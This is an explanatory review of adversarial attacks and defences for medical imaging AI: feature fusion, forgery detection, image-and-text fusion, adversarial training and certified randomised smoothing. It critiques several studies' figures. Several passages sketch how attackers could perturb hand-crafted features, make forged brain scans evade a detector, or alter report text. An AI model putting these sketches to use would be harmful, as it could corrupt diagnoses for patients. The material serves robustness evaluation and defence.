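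FRNet's design relies on its hand-designed features staying stable under imperceptible perturbations, and Luthra and colleagues expect the same of radiomic features. That stability is doubtful for LBP in smooth parts of an image. For example, if a pixel at grey level 100 has four neighbours at 101 and four at 98, raising it by two levels makes all eight neighbours darker than it and changes four of the eight digits in its code. An attacker still has to coordinate many such changes to shift the counts for a whole image, but each one is tiny.

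A direct attack on these systems looks feasible. HOG is close to a smooth function of the pixels, so an attacker can follow its gradient. For LBP, an attacker could replace each brighter-or-darker comparison with a smooth approximation. SIFT and KAZE are harder to attack because they first select which points to describe, but an attacker could hold those points fixed for a few steps at a time and then recompute them. This takes more programming than running PGD on a CNN, which might deter a casual attacker, but the extra work does not show that successful perturbations are rare.

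### AFFETDS and manipulated tumours

AFFETDS detects forged scans and makes no diagnosis. Ali and colleagues collected 774 real brain scans and 604 altered ones, in which they had inserted artificial tumours or used generative networks to replace real tumours with healthy-looking tissue. The system joins 2,048 features from a ResNet-50 to 3,780 from HOG and trains an RBF-kernel SVM on the combined features. It then takes a weighted average of the SVM's probability and that of a separate CNN, which takes the scan itself as input.

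| Classifier | Correct out of 207 test scans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVM on the fused features | 179 | 86.5% |
| CNN | 183 | 88.4% |
| AFFETDS, which averages the two | 190 | 91.8% |

With 207 scans, the margin of error on the last figure is about ±4 percentage points. The fused features did slightly worse than the plain CNN, so any gain came from combining two predictions, not from fusing features. Ali and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage over both baselines across repeated runs with different random seeds. This test measures variation between training runs, not how the systems would compare on a different set of scans.

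The paper also reports an AUC of about 0.80 for AFFETDS, which conflicts with this accuracy. The system correctly classified 83 of 91 altered scans and 107 of 116 real ones, so those 83 scored above the decision threshold and those 107 scored below it. Pairing each of the 83 with each of the 107 gives 84% of all possible pairs of an altered and a real scan, and the altered scan scores higher in every one. The AUC therefore cannot be lower than 0.84. Either the two results come from different runs or different data, or one of them is wrong.

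Ali and colleagues use FGSM and PGD images to train AFFETDS and list an analysis of robustness to adversarial perturbations among their contributions, but they report no accuracy under either attack in the main text. The 91.8% figure is for forgeries that were not designed to evade AFFETDS. A forger trying to evade it could insert a tumour and then perturb the scan until AFFETDS classified it as real.

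### Images and text

A clinical system can also fuse different kinds of data. *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* (Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues, 2025) combined chest X-rays with written reports to separate normal from abnormal cases. Its data, from Indiana University, has 3,999 entries, each with a front view, a side view and a report. An image network produces 2,048 features for each view, and a language model produces 768 for the report.

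They built three versions. Early fusion concatenates all 4,864 features and trains the extractors and a linear head together. Late fusion trains an image classifier and a text classifier separately, freezes them, and trains a final layer on their four outputs. The third version simply adds the two classifiers' logits. To attack the text, the team replaced words with synonyms or deleted half of the words. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100:

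| Attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | Sum of logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.94 | 93.73 | 91.88 |
| PGD on the X-rays, budget 0.03 | 90.54 | 92.25 | 14.65 |
| PGD on the X-rays, budget 0.2 | 18.67 | 83.51 | 3.97 |
| Synonyms in the text | 49.60 | 33.04 | 57.22 |
| Half of the words deleted | 79.94 | 79.68 | 80.66 |
| PGD on the X-rays, budget 0.03, and synonyms | 12.54 | 31.34 | 0.70 |

Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining modalities, or kinds of data, makes a model more robust. The image classifier used in late fusion scored 0.0 alone under PGD at a budget of 0.03, while the fused system scored 92.25. But the text in this experiment includes the findings and impression sections of the radiologist's report, which often state the answer outright. With a phrase such as "No acute pulmonary disease" in the text, a model can classify the case with little use of the X-ray.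 Mozhegova and colleagues acknowledge that their image model performed poorly alone and that the strong language model contributed much of the system's success. A hospital that wants AI to read an X-ray before a radiologist does would not have this text.

The sum of logits did badly because it weights the two classifiers equally. Suppose the text classifier's logit is 4 higher for the right answer than for the wrong one, and PGD has made the image classifier's logit 10 higher for the wrong one. The sum is then 6 higher for the wrong answer. A trained final layer that multiplies the image classifier's logits by 0.1 shrinks its gap to 1, so the right answer leads by 4 − 1 = 3. Early fusion with a linear head also adds an image part and a text part, so its score of 90.54 probably reflects how much joint training made the model rely on each part.

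Relying on the text makes a model vulnerable to changes in the text. Replacing words with synonyms reduced late fusion's score to 33.04, the lowest of the three versions. A person reading the report would notice these edits, because the software that made them produced phrases such as "The lungs are brighten". With both inputs under attack, no version scored above 60.

About 64% of the cases are abnormal, so if "abnormal" counts as the positive answer, a model that always gave that answer would have an F1 score of 78. Some of the higher scores, those of about 80 after word deletion, are barely better than that.

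The image attacks also seem to have been weak. At a budget of 0.2, late fusion scored 79.05 under single-step FGSM but 83.51 under ten-step PGD, which should be the stronger attack. At the same budget, transferring perturbations between the late-fusion and sum-of-logits models gave a score of 0 in one direction, lower than either model's score under direct PGD. An attack with more steps and a loss designed for the fused output would probably lower late fusion's scores.

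*Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise in Pre-trained Medical Vision-Language Models* (2024) argues the opposite, that models that take both images and text are particularly vulnerable because an attacker can perturb both. It cites an attack in which altered pathology images misled PLIP, a model trained on pathology images and their accompanying text. The disagreement is mostly about what the attacker controls. *Attention-Guided Hierarchical Defense for Multimodal Attacks in Vision-Language Models* argues that defence research has concentrated on images and neglected attacks on text or on both together. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) reports that even without an attacker, noise in images and text substantially degrades leading medical models that take both.

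### Noise in the fusion layers

*Improving adversarial robustness of medical imaging systems* proposes a defence based on the observation that perturbations can shift a model's attention away from the lesion. The defence adds noise to the image and random "attention noise" to the layers that compute features. To extend the method to a network that fuses several kinds of data, developers can add attention noise to the layers that combine the features. They can also use a generative model to remove perturbations from the image before it reaches any feature extractor.

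Random noise and denoising can both hide the gradient, as the random ensembles and denoising front ends did. An evaluator should therefore average the gradient over many draws of the noise, and attack the denoiser, feature extractors and fusion layers as a single system.

### An attacker who controls one input

Fusion is more likely to help against an attacker who can alter only one input. Mozhegova and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues on defending fusion models against such attackers. They also note that ordinary fusion brought no advantage in some earlier experiments, and that others found improvements only with specially designed methods.

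The weight a system gives each input affects which attacks it can withstand. Suppose a system averages the probabilities from an X-ray and a text, and each gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.9. If an attacker drives the X-ray's probability to 0, the average falls to 0.45 and the system is wrong. If the text has a weight of 0.7 and the X-ray 0.3, the same attack leaves 0.63 and the system is right, but driving the text's probability to 0 leaves only 0.27. With two inputs, unequal weights can reduce the effect of attacks on one only by increasing the effect of attacks on the other. Late fusion similarly resisted attacks on the X-rays but failed against synonym substitutions in the text.

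A third independent input changes this if each input has its own classifier and the system combines only their probabilities. With equal weights, if the classifiers for the two untouched inputs each give the right diagnosis a probability of 0.8, the average cannot fall below 0.53, however much the attacker alters the third input. This limit does not depend on gradients. Concatenating features offers no such guarantee, because the features of one input can grow large enough to outweigh the rest.

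The system could also compare the inputs and discard the one that contradicts the others. This too works better with three inputs than with two. If an X-ray and a text disagree, the system can detect the conflict but cannot determine which is wrong, so the sensible response is to ask a person. Either approach needs inputs that can each support a diagnosis. For example, a patient's age and a note that she has a cough could not contradict a perturbed X-ray.

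Whether an attacker controls only one input depends on who the attacker is. Malware in an image archive might have no access to the laboratory system or the patient's notes, so checking the image against those records could expose the tampering. A dishonest dermatologist, however, controls both the photograph and the notes that accompany it.

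## Adversarial training and certified guarantees for ensembles

Averaging predictions or joining features leaves each network as sensitive to small input changes as before. Adversarial training reduces that sensitivity, and certification proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction. Both work on a single network, so an ensemble justifies its extra computation only if it does better than one network can.

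### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that still give a low loss after an attacker has altered each image as harmfully as the budget allows. Dong and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights of the model f, δ for the perturbation and y for the correct diagnosis. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, and the developer chooses θ to minimise that maximum. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers usually approximate it with PGD. For each batch of images, they run PGD against the current weights and then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. They have to run PGD again for the next batch because the weights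 have changed.

Adversarial training with seven steps of PGD takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each weight update needs seven backward passes for the attack and one for the update itself. Three adversarially trained networks of the same size therefore take about 24 times as much computation to train as one ordinary network, and three times as much to run.

Adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the model giving up fragile features that help predict the diagnosis. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) suggests that this matters less when test images differ systematically from the training images. On such test sets, adversarially trained models did best on every dataset except one of pneumonia X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class,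 was 45.78% instead of 24.89% on tissue images and 60.90% instead of 27.72% on retinal scans. A hospital whose scanner differs from the one that produced the training data might therefore lose little accuracy, or even gain some, by using an adversarially trained model.

### What one hardened medical model achieves

In the same paper, ordinary models had an accuracy of at most 0.04% under attack, while adversarially trained models had between 57% and 74%, depending on the dataset. To show an advantage, the developers of a medical ensemble would have to attack the complete ensemble and find that it still beats a single adversarially trained model on the same images.

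*SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports higher figures for a vision-language model that answers questions about medical images. The model had adversarial training during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its accuracy was 91.47% on unaltered images and 84.45% under PGD, while models with ordinary fine-tuning fell to about 25%. The attack was probably weaker than it could have been, since white-box PGD reduced the accuracy of the undefended classifiers of Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues to 0%. A stronger attack would probably lower the 84.45% too.

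### Combining hardened models

Combining adversarially trained models in an ensemble helps a little. In the CIFAR-10 voting test described earlier, the vote of three such networks scored about 2.5 percentage points higher than the best of the three.

Mądry and colleagues' results suggest why the gain is so small. When they attacked a hardened network, perturbations computed on a second hardened network did about 60% as much damage as a direct attack, while those computed on an ordinary network did almost none. Hardened networks therefore seem to share many of their remaining weaknesses, which averaging their outputs cannot cancel.

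Mixing hardened and ordinary networks can be worse than using the hardened ones alone. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models that receive images through several feature extractors. The least robust extractor limited the robustness of the whole system, including under stronger attacks. The models were not medical, but the result suggests that adding an ordinary extractor to a fusion system may not make it more robust.

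Developers can also train the members together. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes a method for small ResNets in which the members' disagreements guide the training. In the version with four networks, images on which two of them disagree get more weight in the training of the other two. The method has separate settings for unaltered and perturbed images, so developers can trade clean accuracy for robustness. It still needs the same adaptive tests, but because it builds on adversarial training, it has a better starting point than ensembles such as ADP and GAL, which relied on diversity alone and lost most of their claimed robustness.

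### Ensemble adversarial training

Despite its name, ensemble adversarial training produces a single network. Other networks supply some of the perturbations, but only during training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) developed the method in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* to fix a fault in a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training that uses a one-step attack instead of PGD.

A network can achieve a low loss on one-step perturbations by becoming robust, or by changing its gradient so that the one-step attack finds only weak perturbations. Large ImageNet networks changed their gradients. An Inception v3 network trained on its own one-step perturbations had 73.4% accuracy against the same attack at a budget of 16/256. Moving each image a small random distance before computing the gradient reduced accuracy to 35.2%. Perturbations transferred from an undefended Inception v4 also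 did more damage than the original one-step attack, which is a sign of gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the perturbations from other networks whose weights stayed fixed. The network in training cannot weaken those perturbations by changing its own gradient. Each batch used either the current network or one of the fixed ones, chosen at random, and the attack replaced half of the images. The table shows the results for Inception ResNet v2, another large network. The last column gives accuracy under the most damaging of 20 attacks transferred from networks that had played no part in the training:

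| Perturbations used in training | No attack | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| The network's own | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Its own and those of two fixed networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

The method improved resistance to transferred attacks with almost no loss of clean accuracy. A network trained with it won the first round of a 2017 competition, ahead of 69 other entries, but attackers had no access to the defended models in that round.

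The method was vulnerable to white-box attacks from the start. Tramèr and colleagues reported that iterative attacks, and one-step attacks with a random start, did about as much damage as they had to networks without the extra perturbations. The method's advantage against transferred attacks also shrank later. In a note added in April 2020, the team wrote that the best transferred attack by then cut the accuracy of their most robust network to 22% at a perturbation budget of 16/255. They regarded adversarial training with multi-step attacks as the better defence against both white-box and transferred attacks.

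Adding a third fixed source network to the training of an Inception v3 raised accuracy under the worst transferred attack only from 66.0% to 66.6%, and lowered accuracy under the direct one-step attack from 70.0% to 56.7%. The benefit came mainly from perturbations that the network being trained could not influence, and much less from their variety.

The 2020 note also mentions that training on one-step perturbations with a random start can give white-box robustness comparable to that of multi-step training, if the step size is chosen carefully and training ends early. This takes about two backward passes per batch instead of eight, so an ensemble of hardened networks would take far less compute to train.

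### "Ensemble" in medical defences

Yinusa and Faezipour (2025), in *A multi-layered defense against adversarial attacks in brain tumor classification*, also use the term "ensemble adversarial training". Their network had 96% accuracy on unaltered MRI scans, 32% under FGSM and 13% under PGD. With the defence, accuracy rose to 54% under FGSM and 47% under PGD.

The system has only one diagnostic network, a VGG16. "Ensemble" refers to the training data, which include FGSM and PGD images. The defence also blurs each scan and reduces its number of grey levels, so the results are evidence about adversarial training combined with image processing, not about combining several models. PGD did more damage than FGSM before and after the defence, as expected. But the 47% figure is a fair measure only if the attack took account of the network's new weights and the image processing. Attacks by He and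 colleagues defeated a similar combination of colour reduction and smoothing on every image they tried. Dong and colleagues add that image processing is riskier in medicine because the signs of disease may occupy only a few pixels.

In *CASCADENCE*, Hashmi, Shukla and Bhunia (2026) use "ensemble defence" to mean a sequence of different defences, including adversarial training, JPEG compression and noise. They designed it for federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without exchanging their data. They report 98.21% accuracy under attack, compared with a baseline of 90.87%. If the baseline was also under attack, the attack was probably weak, because an undefended model kept more than 90% accuracy. If it was not, the defended model was more accurate under attack than the baseline was without one, which also needs explaining.

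In other medical studies, "adversarial training" means training on a fixed collection of attacked images. Lal and colleagues mixed original retinal photographs with FGSM images, then with speckle noise, then with DeepFool images, and finally with all three. Ali and colleagues and the SEDA team also trained on attacked images. Unless developers recompute the perturbations as the weights change, they are not solving the min-max problem, and new perturbations may easily fool the finished model.

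No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare one adversarially trained medical model with an ensemble that used the same amount of computation. Chahid and colleagues compare an ensemble that detects attacks with a CNN hardened for a different purpose. A fair test might compare three hardened ResNet-50s with one larger hardened network that takes the same total computation to train and run. The larger network would be a strong alternative, since earlier ImageNet researchers, cited by Tramèr and colleagues, suspected that robustness to multi-step attacks requires larger models.

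### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a stronger attack might still succeed. Randomised smoothing guarantees that changes to an image within a stated distance won't alter the prediction. It uses a network, called the base classifier, to classify many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change if the perturbation has an L2 length below

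R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ at every pixel. pA is the probability that the base classifier gives its most common answer for a noisy copy, and pB is the probability that it gives its second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.50 becomes 0, 0.90 becomes 1.28 and 0.95 becomes 1.64.

If there are only two diagnoses, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.25, a pA of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.32, and a pA of 0.95 gives 0.41.

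The proof is based on the worst possible base classifier. Moving an image by a distance d also moves all its noisy copies by d, which can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most d/σ. In the first example, a perturbation of length 0.10 can lower it from 1.28 to no less than 0.88, so the base classifier still gives the original answer for at least 81% of the noisy copies. At a length of 0.32, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and a longer perturbation might change the majority answer.

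Developers have to estimate pA by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to find the most common answer, then 100,000 new ones to calculate a cautious lower limit for pA. If the limit was not above 0.5, the system abstained. Sampling can make the stated radius too large, and they limited the chance of this to at most 0.1%.

The proof makes no assumptions about the base classifier, which could be a majority vote or a feature-fusion system with a random forest as its head. Gradient masking cannot inflate the result, because the proof does not rely on failed attacks. However, the radius will be useful only if the base classifier is accurate on noisy images, which usually requires training on them.

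Certifying an ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, the screening service with 500 images a day would need about 15 hours to certify each day's images. An answer without a certified radius needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of the pictures, which would send 60 images a day to a specialist. An attacker could also try to make it abstain more often.

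### How an ensemble enlarges the radius

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses an ensemble as the base classifier. Its members classify the same noisy copy of the input, and the system averages their logits before choosing a class.

The noise makes each member's margin fluctuate. A copy gets the wrong answer when the margin falls below zero, so smaller fluctuations around a positive average mean fewer wrong answers and a higher pA. If the members' fluctuations have a correlation of ζ, an ensemble of k members has this much of a single member's variance:

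(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

This equals ζ + (1 − ζ)/k, the expression under the square root in the earlier formula for averaged gradients, with ζ in place of the cosine ρ. For linear models, ζ and ρ are equal, because two models respond alike to random noise to the extent that their gradients point the same way.

Suppose a single model has a pA of 0.90, the margin follows a bell curve and ζ is 0.4. With σ = 0.25 and two diagnoses, the radius grows as follows:

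| Members | Variance compared with one model | pA | Radius R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

As with the averaged gradients, three models already achieve about half of the possible gain. If a diagnosis is wrong on average, averaging makes the error more consistent instead of correcting it, and the system may certify the wrong diagnosis with a larger radius.

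Horváth and colleagues tested ensembles of three ResNet-50s on 500 ImageNet images at noise level σ = 1.0. Each network learned to handle noise in one of three ways: from noisy images alone, with an added penalty for inconsistent predictions, or through adversarial training adapted to smoothing. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated.

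| Training | Members | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 43.6% | 32.6% | 19.4% | 12.2% |
| Noise | 3 | 43.8% | 34.4% | 23.2% | 15.4% |
| Consistency | 1 | 43.2% | 35.0% | 24.4% | 16.6% |
| Consistency | 3 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 20.2% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 40.6% | 33.8% | 25.6% | 18.0% |
| Adversarial | 3 | 38.6% | 34.0% | 27.6% | 21.2% |

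The ensembles did better at every certified radius shown, although some differences are small for a test on 500 images. The average certified radius rose by 11% with noise training, 8% with consistency training and 5% with adversarial training. For ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, the gains were 21%, 7% and 3% respectively. Ensembling seems to help least when the networks are already trained against attacks.

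These members differed only in their random seeds. That gives weak protection against an attacker who searches for a flaw they share, but for smoothing, it is enough that the members respond somewhat differently to random noise. The certificate then covers every perturbation within the radius, including one designed to fool all the members.

### Ensembles at equal compute

Horváth and colleagues also asked whether the extra computation would be better used on a single larger network. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three ResNet-20s trained on noisy images had a larger average certified radius than one ResNet-110, though together they had 47% as many parameters. With consistency training, the ensemble needed five ResNet-20s to beat the ResNet-110, which brought it to 79% as many parameters.

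The same computation could instead be used to classify more noisy copies with a single network, but this mainly makes the estimate of pA more precise without raising pA. In one example based on their statistical model, going from one network to 50 increased the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many copies with one network increased it by 28%. Using more copies worked better only for the largest radii, which no system can certify from a small sample.

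Two shortcuts reduce the computation needed to run the ensemble. If the first few members agree on a noisy copy, the system can skip the rest. Stopping when the first two of ten members agreed kept 81% of the gain in radius and made certification about three times as fast. A developer who needs only a particular radius can also start with 100 copies and add more if the result is unclear, which reduced the number of copies by a factor of up to 55.

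This is better evidence for ensembles than any of the medical studies provides, because it combines a guarantee with a comparison at equal compute. But it used everyday photographs, and the gain is in the certified radius, which may not be large enough to matter.

### From a radius to grey levels

A budget of ε = 0.01 on a 224-by-224 greyscale image allows an L2 distance of up to 2.24, more than five times the radius of 0.41 in the example. To stay within that radius, an attacker who changes every pixel equally must change each one by less than 0.0018, or about half a grey level out of 255. Changing every pixel by one whole grey level gives an L2 distance of 0.88, which the certificate does not cover. Ma and colleagues defeated undefended medical models with changes no larger than this.

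The radius covers larger changes per pixel when fewer pixels are changed. An attacker restricted to 100 pixels could change each by about 10 grey levels and still be within 0.41. A perturbation outside the radius may also fail to change the prediction, since the radius is only a guaranteed minimum.

Certifying a radius of 2.24 with a pA of 0.95 would take noise with σ = 1.36, more than the whole range from black to white. With σ = 0.25, even 100,000 identical answers would certify a radius of only about 0.95. Stronger noise also hides the disease. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, accuracy without an attack fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.50 and 44% at 1.00. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that find that this trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent in smoothing.

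Larger images tolerate stronger noise because the eye or a network can average it over more pixels. An image with four times as many pixels along each side can withstand about four times the σ, so the certified radius can be four times as large. But the L2 distance allowed by ε = 0.01 grows by the same factor, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same. Small lesions would benefit least, since they cover few pixels.

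### Adding an accurate model to a certified one

A different kind of ensemble can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) mixes the probabilities of an ordinary classifier and a robust one and shows how to certify the mixture's robustness.

Suppose there are two diagnoses and the smoothed model has a weight of 0.8 in the mixture. If it gives the right diagnosis a probability above 0.625, it contributes more than 0.5, so the mixture is right even if an attacker has driven the ordinary model's probability to zero. With σ = 0.25, a smoothed probability of 0.90 stays above 0.625 for any perturbation shorter than 0.24, compared with a guarantee of 0.32 for the smoothed model alone.

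In return, the ordinary model can correct the smoothed one when there is no attack. If the smoothed model gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.45 and the ordinary model gives it 0.99, the mixture gives it 0.56. The ordinary network in the paper's certified experiment had 98.50% clean accuracy, so such corrections could make the mixture much more accurate than a smoothed model alone. If the ordinary model had a weight of 0.5 or more, this argument would give no guarantee, because an attacker who controlled that model could outvote any smoothed prediction.

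### Certificates for medical images

Research on certified medical models began only recently. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies randomised smoothing to segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to an organ or a tumour. *CalCErt* (2026) describes earlier work on segmentation that combined smoothing with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. A denoiser can make an ordinary attack fail without making a system robust, but it cannot make a correctly calculated smoothing certificate invalid.

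*CalCErt* certifies calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. An attacker could lower the confidence in serious diagnoses without changing any diagnosis, so that a clinic that refers patients above a fixed confidence threshold would miss those patients. Calibration also matters in an ensemble that averages probabilities, because an overconfident member has too much influence on the result. *CalCErt* describes its work as a first step on a problem previously unexplored in medical imaging.

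No one appears to have published a certified accuracy for an ensemble that diagnoses disease from medical images. Horváth and colleagues have released their code, and their method works with any classifier trained on noisy images, so researchers could test it on chest X-rays or retinal photographs without developing a new technique. They would have to report the image size along with the certified radius, because a radius of 0.41 allows every pixel of a 56-by-56 image to change four times as much as every pixel of a 224-by-224 image.
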